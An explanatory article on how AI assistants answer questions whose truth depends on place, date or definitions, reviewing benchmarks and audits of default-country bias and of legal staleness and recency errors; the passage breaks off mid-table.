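# How AI assistants should handle questions whose true answer depends on jurisdiction, era or framework

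## What does it mean for a true answer to depend on place, time or framework?

Some questions have one true answer only after someone has fixed a place, a date or a set of definitions. People who put such questions to an AI assistant (a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) often leave that detail out. Three short examples:

- What is the minimum drinking age?
- Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?
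- Is zero a natural number?

The drinking age depends on place and time. It is 18 in most countries and 21 in the United States, though the US territories of Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands set it at 18. South Australia lowered its drinking age from 21 to 20 in 1968 and to 18 in 1971.

Who the British prime minister is depends on the date. Keir Starmer held the office from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026, according to the British government's page *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP*. Andy Burnham took over that day, according to *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), and was still in office on 7 December 2026, when PBS News published *Britain to supply Ukraine with more long-range missiles* (2026).

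Whether zero is a natural number depends on the framework, meaning the definitions, axioms or classification rules someone uses to answer. Many textbooks start the natural numbers at 1. The usual construction in set theory starts with the empty set and calls it 0, which makes zero a natural number by definition. Research into zero could not decide between the two, because neither answer rests on a factual error.

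### The context parameter

The missing detail is the context parameter: the place, date or framework that someone must fix before the question has one true answer. A question that leaves out a context parameter on which its answer depends is underspecified. In symbols,

a = f(q, c)

where q is the question, c is a value of the context parameter and a is the true answer. The answer to q depends on context if there are two values, c₁ and c₂, for which f(q, c₁) ≠ f(q, c₂). This is close to the definition that Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SITUATEDQA*, gave for questions that depend on time or on place. Frameworks fit the same formula, with a textbook's definition or a rulebook standing in for c.

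An answer can depend on place, time or framework without being a matter of opinion. Stating that context in the answer removes the dependence. For example, "The drinking age in Ohio is 21" names the place, so it is as true for a reader in Berlin as for one in Cleveland.

For some values of c, the formula gives no answer. Nobody was chief executive of Google before Google existed, for example, and Zhang and Choi set such cases aside. The value of c must also be specific enough to give a single answer. "Who was prime minister in 2022?" has three, since the government's list of *Past Prime Ministers* shows Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak all in office that year. And c need not be where or when the user is typing. Someone in Texas who asks about the drinking age while planning a holiday in Portugal probably wants the Portuguese one. Philosophers of language have competing theories about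 what fixes c.

### Four things that look similar

"How much does a crane weigh?" is ambiguous because a crane may be a bird or a machine, so the listener does not yet know which question the speaker is asking. "What is the minimum drinking age?" is the same question in Ohio and in Bavaria, although the answer differs. The surrounding words usually show which sense of an ambiguous word is intended, but they seldom show which country a question is about. Zhang and Choi also argue for treating missing context separately from ambiguous wording, partly because people often see nothing ambiguous in a question that has a single answer where and when they ask it, since they take their own place and time for granted.

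The question of whether zero is a natural number could also be called ambiguous, because "natural number" has two definitions, and the line between ambiguity and dependence on a framework is not sharp. It differs from ordinary ambiguity in that the two definitions agree about every number except zero, and each belongs to a working system of other definitions. Someone who asks about cranes also knows which kind they mean, while someone who asks about zero may well not know that there are two conventions, and telling them so may be the most useful part of the answer.

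Other questions have one true answer that nobody knows. An example is how many people lived in Britain on the day Julius Caesar first landed there. The place and date are fixed and no framework is in doubt, but nobody counted. An assistant should give an estimate with a range and say that nobody knows the exact number, rather than ask the user for more context, which wouldn't help.

Whether coriander tastes better than parsley is a matter of taste. The formula could be extended to cover it by letting c be a person, and some philosophers do roughly that. Zhang and Choi mention individual preferences as a kind of context that later work might add. In practice, though, no statute or reference book lists the values of f, so an assistant can describe the two herbs and help the user choose, but it has no correct answer to report.

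There are also real disputes within one framework. Economists reached opposite conclusions from different data about whether New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase reduced employment in fast-food restaurants, even though they agreed on the state, the year and what counts as a job. An assistant should set out the evidence on each side and say how strong it is. Answering "It depends where you are" would be false and would present a disagreement as a difference in local rules.

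### The possible responses

Suppose a user asks how old one has to be to buy alcohol, and gives no place. An assistant has six broad options.

| Response | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | Assumes one value of the parameter without naming it | "21." |
| Stated assumption | Answers for one value, names it and invites correction | "21, if you're in the United States. Tell me if you're somewhere else." |
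| Conditional answer | Gives the result for each of several values | "21 in US states, 18 in Australia." |
| General answer | Says only what holds across the values | "Each country sets its own age, and 18 is the most common." |
| Clarifying question | Asks for the missing parameter before answering | "Where will you be buying it?" |
| Abstention | Withholds a definite answer | "I can't give an age without knowing the place." |

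Some benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) use "abstention" more loosely, and count clarifying questions and answers from several perspectives under it.

Stating an assumption lets the user notice when it is wrong. Suppose a user in Sydney asks for the legal drinking age, and the assistant assumes they are in the United States. If it answers only "21", the answer is false for that user, and nothing in the reply reveals the mistake. If it answers "21, if you're in the United States", the answer is true but useless to them, and they can immediately see why.

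### What an assistant has to go on

An assistant rarely learns c directly, so it relies on clues. The first source is its training data, which ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in June 2026, Starmer is the latest prime minister in the data, because Burnham replaced him after that date. The company that deploys the assistant can add hidden instructions, usually called a system prompt, which may include today's date or the fact that the product serves tenants in Scotland. The conversation may contain a price in rupees or a mention of a landlord in Leeds. Some products also store memories of earlier chats, which can include a user's home town, though probably not where the user is this week.

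Many assistants can also search the web. Search helps most with time, because it can find a rule or a name that changed after the cutoff. It helps much less with place, because an assistant can look up the drinking age in any country but must first determine which country the user means. The user's language is a weak clue, since English, Spanish and Arabic are each spoken under many legal systems.

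### SituatedQA: the first systematic study

Zhang and Choi carried out the first systematic study of these questions in 2021. They took English questions from four collections, mainly NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. Three crowdworkers judged whether the answer to each question depended on time (about 9,000 questions) or place (about 2,000).

Questions that depended on place were hard to find, because annotators of the older collections had often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi made their own by deleting the place names from questions that had them. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1 October 1996 for Nigeria and 1959 for the United States. Crowdworkers wrote a short timeline for each question that depended on time, with the current answer, the previous one and the dates of each. For questions that depended on place, they added answers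 for up to two more places.

About 16.5% of NQ-Open questions had answers that depended on context. The share in the finished dataset is much higher, roughly 30 to 40%, because the study deliberately oversampled questions with answers in tables. Pilot tests had shown that these depend on time more often. In the training portion, workers marked 42% of the questions with answers in tables as dependent on time, against 11% of those with answers in running text. The dataset's figure for place reveals even less about ordinary use, because the place names were removed as part of the study. The study could not measure how often real users omit a country that matters.

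Zhang and Choi then tested two kinds of system. A retrieval system took its answers from Wikipedia passages it looked up, while a "closed-book" system answered from what it had learned in training. An answer had to match the stored one exactly to count as correct. This standard is harsh. Zhang and Choi themselves scored only 57% on time-dependent questions and 34% on place-dependent ones, partly because a date in a different format counted as wrong. The scores are therefore more useful compared with one another than as absolute measures.

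With no context in the question, the retrieval system gave the right answer for the intended place 6.1% of the time and an answer that was right for at least one of the annotated places 22.6% of the time. Much of that gap is unavoidable, since a system that sees no place gives the same answer for Nigeria as for the United States. Adding the place to the question, as in "in Tokyo", raised accuracy to 25.0%. Adding the date, as in "as of 2017", did not improve accuracy (19.4% before, 18.6% after). With the date added, 26.4% of the answers were right for some date on the timeline, so the system often answered for a date other than the one it was given. Further training on examples with dates raised accuracy for time to 23.0%.

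The same test gave early evidence of which places models assume by default. When the retrieval system had to guess the place, it was right on 23.8% of questions about the United States, 10.0% of those about India and 2.9% of those about rarely mentioned places. Zhang and Choi concluded that the models leaned heavily towards the United States and India. That is believable for the United States, but the figure for India represents only two correct answers out of 20.

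Newer reference material helped only modestly. Replacing a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021 raised accuracy from 7.2% to 11.5% on questions whose answers had changed in between, while accuracy on questions with stable answers stayed near 27%. The updated facts were available, but the system still tended to answer as if it were 2018. Extra training on newer answers raised accuracy on the changed questions to 17.2%.

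Recognising that a question depended on context was much easier than answering it. A version of BERT, a small language model, trained only for this task, classified 93.8% of test questions correctly for time and 80.7% for place, close to the 94% and 84% achieved by new human annotators. The figure for place may overstate the model's ability, because deleting a name can leave an odd-sounding sentence that hints at the correct classification. Still, these systems are tiny by present standards, so a current assistant that silently assumes a default can probably tell that the answer varies.

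### INCLUDE-2.0: exam questions from 86 countries

A much larger test appeared in November 2026. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university, professional and licensing exams. They sorted the questions into four classes:

- region-agnostic, where the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics;
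- region-conditional, where the same question can have different correct answers in different regions, as with speed limits, voting ages and prescription rules;
- region-anchored, where the question is about one region and the answer is a fixed, widely documented fact;
- region-embedded, where the answer is also fixed but mostly recorded in local sources, as with folk customs.

The region-conditional class corresponds to context dependence. It includes questions about one named country's law if the answer could differ in other countries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assigned the labels and was instructed to check for this class first. It agreed with human annotators on about 80% of a sample of 100 questions.

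The class Romanou and colleagues define is somewhat broader than context dependence, however, because it also includes historical interpretations, religious and political positions, and disputed events, where accepted answers vary between national curricula. Speed limits do change at a border, but what happened in a disputed massacre is the same even if two countries' schoolbooks disagree about it. A candidate who gives the examiner's answer has therefore matched an authority but may not have stated a truth. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of presenting one authority's view as fact, and they frame their questions as tests of whether a model matches a stated regional context.

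On region-conditional questions in the original language, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 77.7%, GPT-5.5 76.2%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 75.9% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 64.8%. All four scored 7 to 15 points higher on region-anchored facts. The best model with downloadable weights, Gemma 4-31B, scored 66.5%. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

Translating the questions into English lowered the region-conditional scores of Gemini and Claude by about 8 points each. Poor translation may explain much of Gemini's drop, since Gemini also lost 5.6 points on region-agnostic questions, which don't depend on local rules. Claude lost only 1 point on those, which gives some reason to suspect that Claude, at least, answers questions about a country's rules less reliably when they are asked in English. This matters to migrants and travellers.

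The test instructions named the country each question came from, so the scores measure whether a model knows the local rule when told the country. Separate audits of national defaults measure which country a model assumes when none is named. Even with the country supplied, the three best models missed nearly a quarter of the region-conditional questions, so an assistant can ask a user where they live, get a clear reply, and still give the wrong rule.

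## Which country's rules do assistants assume when the user names none?

The instructions for the INCLUDE-2.0 exam questions named a country, but people who ask a chatbot about a rental deposit or a dismissal often don't, so the assistant has to decide which country's rules to apply.

When users named no country, early chatbots often defaulted to the United States. In *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Ryan and Hardie put six questions of the kind that reach the Open University's free law clinic in Britain to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. The first answers often relied on American law, frequently without mentioning it. For most questions, the researchers got English law only after asking whether any applied. The test was small and those models are now obsolete, but later audits have looked for the same fault with far more questions.

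### An audit in English and Chinese

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), Wang and Suresh ran the most direct test. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that named a country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. They tested four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese models (DeepSeek-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

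Every prompt ran under three conditions: with no system prompt, with one telling the model to be helpful, direct and concise, and with one telling it to "give only one answer". This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers. A human annotator who could not see the models' names labelled each answer by whose rules it mainly used. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83%.

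The table pools results from the seven models, using Wang and Suresh's figures for the American and Chinese groups. Numbers are percentages of answers, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several compared | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
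| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful, concise | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Helpful, concise | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

In the study's headline results, models that had to give one answer used US rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts. The English figure describes an unusual situation. With no system prompt, fewer than a quarter of the answers to English prompts settled on the United States, while almost half compared several countries and another quarter stayed general.

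When the prompts were in Chinese, about half the answers used Chinese rules even when nothing pushed the model to choose, and demanding one answer barely changed that. In English, the American default appeared mostly when the models were told to give only one answer, which tripled the share of answers using American rules. Telling them to be direct and concise left that share almost unchanged. A company that writes the stricter instruction into its product, perhaps just to stop the assistant rambling, could therefore get answers that give only American law where the assistant would otherwise have carefully compared countries.

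The developer's nationality mattered less than the user's language. Under the one-answer instruction, the Chinese models used US rules for 81.1% of English prompts, more than the American models did (69.6%). Under all three conditions, all seven models used US rules more often for English prompts than for Chinese ones, and Chinese rules more often for Chinese prompts. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Across the three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash used US rules for 54% of English prompts and GPT-5.4 for 25%.

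Of the forced English answers, 16% chose another single jurisdiction, and some of those choices were probably sensible. The prompts cover value-added tax, which the United States doesn't levy, and personal data protection, where the European Union's regulation is the best-known law.

One limit of the audit is that its prompts are noun phrases, like encyclopaedia headings, which invite an overview. Someone whose employer has withheld a week's pay would write about the pay, and may get a more committed answer or give more clues about where they live. Another limit is that some of the 60 prompts contain clues to a jurisdiction. "Labor unions" is American spelling for what a British worker would call trade unions, and the Chinese prompt on administrative appeals uses mainland China's legal term for the procedure, which has a different name in Taiwan. A model that picked up on such wording was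 using a real clue. Only some of the prompts have this problem, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The labels also don't record whether an answer states its assumption about the country, and this matters to users. An answer that opens "In the United States" and one that quotes American rules without naming the country both count as US. The audit has no label for clarifying questions either.

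Wang and Suresh tested only two languages and did not study users, so they did not measure whether people noticed when an assistant assumed the wrong country or whether they acted on its answer. They cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax guidance that had applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. This shows that the mistake reaches people, but not how often.

### Real questions and web search

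*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used 3,077 English questions selected from logs of what people asked chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Most were about money, health, law, politics, security and moral or religious matters. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them with and without web search, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers against written criteria.

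To check for US bias, the grader first looks for a sign of the user's country in the question. A US state or an American tax form such as the W-2 points to the United States, while "NHS" or a price in a currency other than dollars points elsewhere. If there is no such sign, an answer fails when it treats American regulators, dollar amounts, licences or legal concepts as though they applied everywhere. It passes if it says prominently that the information is American, or tells the user to check local rules. One user asked, "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The answer listed the IRS, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the US government's jobs website, which would be little help to a trainee in the UK.

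Without search, about 9% of answers failed. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 24% of English answers that used US rules in the Wang and Suresh audit with no system prompt, because the 9% is a share of all the WildSEEK questions. Only 247 of the 3,077 are about law, and many, such as "Foods high in protein", have the same answer everywhere and can hardly fail. The failure rate must be higher among questions whose answer depends on a country the user didn't name.

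The figure is also a count of missing warnings, not wrong answers. Some of the people in those logs were presumably in the United States, so the American answer was correct for them.

Web search might be expected to help, since it gives the model access to other countries' official pages. Overall, it made things worse, and the failure rate rose from 9.1% to 13.1%. The three models did not move together, however:

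| Model | Factual questions, no search | Factual questions, with search | Analytical questions, no search | Analytical questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

With search, Gemini improved by about a third, GPT-5.4 got worse from a low starting point, and Claude's failure rate doubled from 10% to 21%. The average obscures Gemini's improvement, but reporting only that improvement would leave out Claude's larger deterioration. Ceron and colleagues report a statistically significant change only for Gemini, but they tested only for reductions in failures, so they could not have detected a rise. Each cell has more than a thousand questions, so Claude's increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

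It is unclear why search has this effect. One guess is that an English search without a place name brings up many American pages, and the model repeats what it finds. Ceron and colleagues speculate that smaller models such as Flash-Lite may gain more from retrieved documents.

All these percentages are rough because people disagree about what counts as US bias. For example, one annotated answer recommends Craigslist, DoorDash and Uber to someone who wants to make money easily, and it is debatable whether that is American framing or simply a list of apps. Two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.28 on this criterion (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), which rose to 0.40 after discussion. On the other criteria with reported figures, kappa after discussion was about 0.8 or higher. The automatic grader was compared with the final human labels on only 31 answers and matched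 83% of them.

In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers suit the country the user is in. They invented users with known countries and gave them questions such as which of "our banks" pays the best interest. Many of the location questions came from Zhang and Choi's SituatedQA dataset. When GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B saw only the question, their answers fitted the user's country 9.8% of the time on average. In most answers, the models assumed the United States or another Western country. They rarely said that the answer depended on the place or asked where the user was.

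The 9.8% depends heavily on which countries the researchers gave their users. If all the users had been American, the same behaviour would have scored much higher. The researchers also scored each answer by the country it was most tailored to, so a careful general answer probably got no credit. It is more telling that the models so readily committed to one part of the world, when those in the Wang and Suresh audit often compared countries. The wording may explain some of the difference, because someone who writes "our banks" plainly expects an answer about one country, and a model has to pick one to give that answer.

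### Where the defaults may come from

Wang and Suresh discuss several possible causes. The simplest is training data. Only about 8% of the text used to train Llama 3 was in languages other than English. Apart from code and mathematics, most of the rest was English, and much English web text comes from the United States. If "income tax" mostly appears near "IRS" in the training text, a model will tend to produce them together. Chinese terms for taxes and pensions may likewise appear mostly alongside mainland Chinese institutions, and seldom in discussions of several countries. That would explain why Chinese prompts so consistently produce answers about one country, while English prompts produce a mixture of American, comparative and general answers.

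Human feedback may also lead assistants to assume American rules. After the initial training, developers adjust a model using people's judgements of its answers. If those people are mostly American, an answer about American law may look right to them. Wang and Suresh cite earlier surveys in which models' default opinions were closest to those of people in the United States and Western Europe. This support is indirect because the surveys concern opinions rather than tax rules.

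The third possibility is hidden localisation, in which a company's own system prompt varies with the user's language or region.

None of the audits separates these causes, as Wang and Suresh acknowledge about their own. Wang and Suresh ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own computers, so no company's servers could add instructions, and these models showed the same link between language and country as the others. The pattern therefore seems to appear without hidden localisation, though localisation may strengthen it in commercial products. Researchers could separate the effects of training data and human feedback by giving a model the same prompts before and after the feedback stage.

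### Clues to the user's country

An assistant can guess the country from the user's language, currency, device location and any earlier chats it remembers, but each clue is unreliable for identifiable groups of users.

| Clue | Migrants | Travellers | People asking for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | A Chinese speaker in Toronto gets mainland Chinese employment law | An Australian in Tokyo asks in English about the local drink-driving limit | A man in Madrid asks in Spanish about his grandmother's pension in Argentina |
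| Currency | An Indian worker in Dubai gives her savings in rupees | A Briton quotes a hotel bill in euros but wants to know about a British credit card | A mother in Ohio gives her son's rent in Edinburgh in dollars |
| Memory | Old chats describe life before the move | A saved home town says nothing about this week's trip | The memories are about the asker |
| Device location | Right for today's rent, wrong for a pension earned abroad | Right for the speed limit, wrong for the tax return at home | The phone is in the wrong country |

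Language is the clue that models demonstrably use to assume a country, but it is weaker evidence than their behaviour implies because several countries can share a language. *Location Not Found* (2026) describes a set of questions for such shared languages and lists 20 countries for Spanish and seven each for English and French. The English list leaves out India and Nigeria, where English has official status.

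A person who writes to an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google chatbot in Chinese is quite likely to live outside mainland China, because the companies have not offered their chatbots there, even though most people who read Chinese live there. With no system prompt, the American models in the Wang and Suresh audit still used China's rules for 42.9% of prompts written in Chinese. Recent immigrants are most exposed to this error, because they often don't yet know the names of the local agencies and so are unlikely to notice when an answer describes the wrong ones.

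Some currencies identify a country better than others. A price in Swiss francs points strongly to Switzerland, but a dollar sign could also come from Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Singapore. The WildSEEK criteria sensibly treat it as American only when the user seems to mean US dollars. Names of institutions are stronger evidence but can still mislead. The same criteria list "Medicare" as a sign of the United States, but Australia's public health insurance is also called Medicare.

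Memory looks more promising, because people who chat with an assistant for months reveal a lot about where they live. Okite and colleagues tested how much of this information a model can use. The share of answers that fit the user's country rose from 9.8% to 82.6% when they showed the models the one past conversation that revealed the country, and to 99.7% when they stated the country directly.

The conversation that reveals the user's country is hard to find because most memory systems search past chats for text that resembles the new question. A question about savings accounts doesn't resemble a chat about preparing for a panel of technology leaders in Bengaluru, even though that chat shows that the user is in India. Okite and colleagues gave five memory systems histories of 200 conversations and checked whether the relevant one appeared among the top five results. On the hard part of the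 test, which covers location, age and religion, the most basic system found it 0.7% of the time and the best one 3.2%.

Those figures exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose conversations that hinted at the user's country but were unlike the question, and surrounded them with irrelevant ones that resembled it. They also never had the user state the country outright. An assistant could much more easily help someone who asked about renting in Manchester last month and asks about a deposit today.

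Still, the contrast between 3.2% and 99.7% suggests that assistants could easily improve by saving the user's country as a plain fact and supplying it with every question, rather than relying on a search to find it. The saved fact needs a date and a way to correct it, because people move.

An assistant can also find the right conversation and still miss the user's country. One invented user had mentioned the Dictionary of Canadian Biography and talked of volunteering "here". When GPT-5.4-mini was shown that chat and asked for the best law school in the country, it suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford. The model missed a hint that the user was in Canada, but the hint was fairly weak, since people outside Canada read about Canadian history too.

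None of the three audits gave the models a device location, so there is no comparable evidence of how well they use it. Device location is probably the best single clue to where a person is at the moment, but whether that place's rules apply depends on the question. A Canadian on holiday in Spain has to follow Spanish speed limits but still file a Canadian tax return. Lawyers call the fact that ties an issue to a particular legal system a connecting factor. It differs from one issue to another, so an assistant that knew exactly where the user was would still need to work out which fact counts.

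People who ask on someone else's behalf are the hardest to serve, because every clue about their location can point to the wrong country. Suppose a woman in Chicago asks what notice her brother's landlord must give him but doesn't mention that he rents in Dublin. Her American English and years of saved chats about Chicago point to Illinois, and each further clue makes the assistant more confident. If the assistant said its answer was for Illinois, she could tell that it didn't apply to her brother. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the location or state the scope of their answer at the start, though they accept that frequent questions would burden users.

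### When the user does name the place

Naming the place settles which rules the assistant should apply, but the assistant may know some places' rules better than others. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, tested this with 100 everyday legal problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic, taken from an American advice forum on Reddit. They removed all local detail and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three leading models of late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer, cite the exact provision and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the provisions.

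The summaries contained errors in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Those figures include small slips, such as citing the neighbouring subsection for a rule the model otherwise described correctly. Serious errors appeared in 24%, 37% and 46% of cases, respectively. The lawyers did not grade the advice, so a user could have received the right answer with a bad citation. The models are now two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to today's assistants, but the ranking of the cities may well still hold, given its likely cause.

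Curran and colleagues suspect that models describe a law more accurately when more people have written about it. California has about 39 million people, while New South Wales, which includes Sydney, has about 8 million. In the Sydney answers, summaries of the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, were wrong 39% of the time. The models cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and never summarised it accurately. If population size is the reason, people in small jurisdictions get worse answers even when they say where they live.

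Newer models do much better, at least on multiple-choice questions about large jurisdictions. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes legal situations in neutral terms and asks what follows under the law of China, California or Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval; in California, the teenager may be able to cancel it; and in Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max scored between 97.8% and 100%.

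That near-perfect result is partly due to how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an item only if three other language models agreed on the answer and cited matching law, and lawyers then reviewed what was left. This removes mistakes, but also the questions that models find hard. Scores were much lower on the INCLUDE-2.0 exams, which cover far more countries. Even on CrossLex, the models were poor at naming the law behind a correct answer, with citations scoring between 46 and 61 out of 100 for overlap with the right sources.

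A harder task gave the models a pool of conclusions and asked them to match one to each jurisdiction. Claude matched all three correctly on 86.9% of the items, Qwen on 71.8%, GPT-5.6 on 43.7% and Gemini on 40.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can identify the possible outcomes and still attach them to the wrong legal systems. An assistant that gives a separate answer for each jurisdiction could make the same mistake.

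The scores for single jurisdictions support that reading better for some models than for others. A model that swaps China and Germany still gets California right, so a model that mixes up jurisdictions should score much higher on each one than on all three together. Qwen does, with 94.4% for Germany and 89.9% for California against 71.8% for all three, and Claude shows a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-5.6 scored only 47% to 51% on each jurisdiction, barely above its 43.7% for all three, so it apparently got every jurisdiction wrong on many items. Gemini's scores are similar. Both models may have had trouble with the task's format rather than with the law, especially since their close predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the models that had agreed on the answers when Yang and colleagues selected the items.

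Users can also name a place that is too large to determine which rules apply. Each Australian state has its own tenancy law, and Ryan and Hardie point out that the rules on renting and divorce differ between parts of the UK. An assistant may also lack facts other than the place. Legal experts who reviewed chatbots for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) complained that the chatbots did not ask for the facts a sound analysis needs. One expert thought the most important thing to establish for a homeowner facing foreclosure was the owner's financial situation.

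## Which period's rules and facts do assistants apply?

An assistant that knows which country's law applies also needs the right version of that law, since it may have changed. Three dates can differ: when the user asks, when the events happened, and when the model's training data ends.

Suppose a tenant in Germany asks in December 2026 whether an email was enough to object to a landlord's notice. German law required a signed letter until the end of 2024 and has accepted an email since 1 January 2025. The answer depends on when the tenant sent the objection, not on when they ask about it. An objection emailed in February 2024 was invalid, even though the same email would have been valid in February 2025.

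*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses the 2025 email to illustrate staleness, which means applying a rule or fact that has since been replaced. A model whose training data ends in 2024 is likely to apply the old rule and call the email invalid. A newer model could make the opposite mistake, recency bias, which means applying the newest rule where an older one governs. It could then call the 2024 email valid. Training on newer text should reduce staleness, but it does nothing to stop recency bias and could make it worse.

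Facts also change over time, but the wording of a question usually shows which date it is about. "Who is the prime minister?" is about today, while "Who was prime minister when I moved here?" is about the day of the move. For legal questions, the wording often isn't enough, because legal rules determine which version of a law applies.

### Why an old rule can still apply

The main rule is non-retroactivity, which means that a new law does not apply to earlier events. Kryvoi and Matos (2021), in *Non-Retroactivity as a General Principle of Law*, trace it to ancient Rome. Cicero argued that people should be able to rely on the law without the state interfering with their rights afterwards. For example, nobody should go to prison for something they did legally on Monday because parliament banned it on Tuesday.

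Most countries, and perhaps all, follow the principle that criminal laws should not apply retroactively. The principle is weaker in other areas of law. Kryvoi and Matos found no general principle of international law against retroactive administrative law, and governments pass such laws, for example to withdraw subsidies or to charge companies for past environmental damage. Britain and Australia have passed retroactive tax laws. An assistant therefore can't rely on the date of the events alone, and has to check whether a later law applies to them.

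Large legal reforms often include rules for old cases. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Chinese courts handle the change. The old law generally governs earlier events, but the Code can apply to them if it protects people's rights better or fills a gap in the old law. A contract can fall under both the old law and the Code. If two companies signed a contract in 2019 and disagree about a 2022 delivery, the Code governs the dispute because the delivery came after it took effect.

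### One blood sample, two questions

Prior and colleagues give another example of how an assistant should reason. On 3 March 2017, a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech. The officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty at the local court. Was the order lawful?

1. The relevant provision is section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure.
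2. The version in force on 3 March 2017 required a judge's order, unless waiting for one would endanger the evidence.
3. A judge was available, so the officer had no such excuse.
4. The order was therefore unlawful.

A new version that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order a blood sample themselves when they suspect drink-driving. The same order would have been lawful under that version, so a model that correctly applies the current text still gets the wrong answer.

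If the driver also asks whether a court can use the sample as evidence, the newer version may apply. Putzke and Putzke, in *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen*, discuss a real case that a higher court in Rostock decided in November 2017. Police had taken a driver's blood in December 2016 without a judge's order. Without deciding whether that was lawful, the court held that the result was usable because new rules of procedure apply immediately to cases still in progress unless the legislature says otherwise.

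Putzke and Putzke agree with the court. They argue that non-retroactivity protects people who need to know in advance what they may do, and that procedural rules don't govern how drivers behave. They also report the opposing view, that the state needs legal authority before it takes someone's blood and can't acquire that authority afterwards. Other German courts have sided with the Rostock court, according to IWW's *Wegfall des Richtervorbehalts*.

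The rules of March 2017 therefore determine whether the order was lawful, but the rules in force when the court decides determine whether the sample is usable. An assistant has to work out which event matters for the user's question before it can look up the right rules. Courts face a similar task when they choose between the laws of different places.

### Testing for staleness and recency bias

Prior and colleagues built a test for both mistakes. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions with model answers, based on past and present versions of six German statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked the questions and answers and kept 312 pairs. They rejected the rest mainly because the change in the law was only editorial or didn't affect the result, the question combined several questions, or the answer contained a legal error.

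Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on a legal change made after 1 November 2024 and test whether a model's knowledge is out of date. The other 197 require an older version of the law, and 84 of those combine several provisions. In one, an auditor carelessly approves false accounts in March 2020 and costs a company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law would wrongly award the full loss.

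The researchers tested the models alone, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval that supplied only law in force on the relevant date. One kind looked for provisions whose text resembled the question, and the other had the model choose from the statute's table of contents. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. A legal expert independently graded 192 of them and agreed closely with Gemini on whether the outcome was right (a kappa of 0.86). The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome.

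| Questions | Model | Alone | Web search | Date filter, similar text | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Law changed after cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Older law, one provision | GPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
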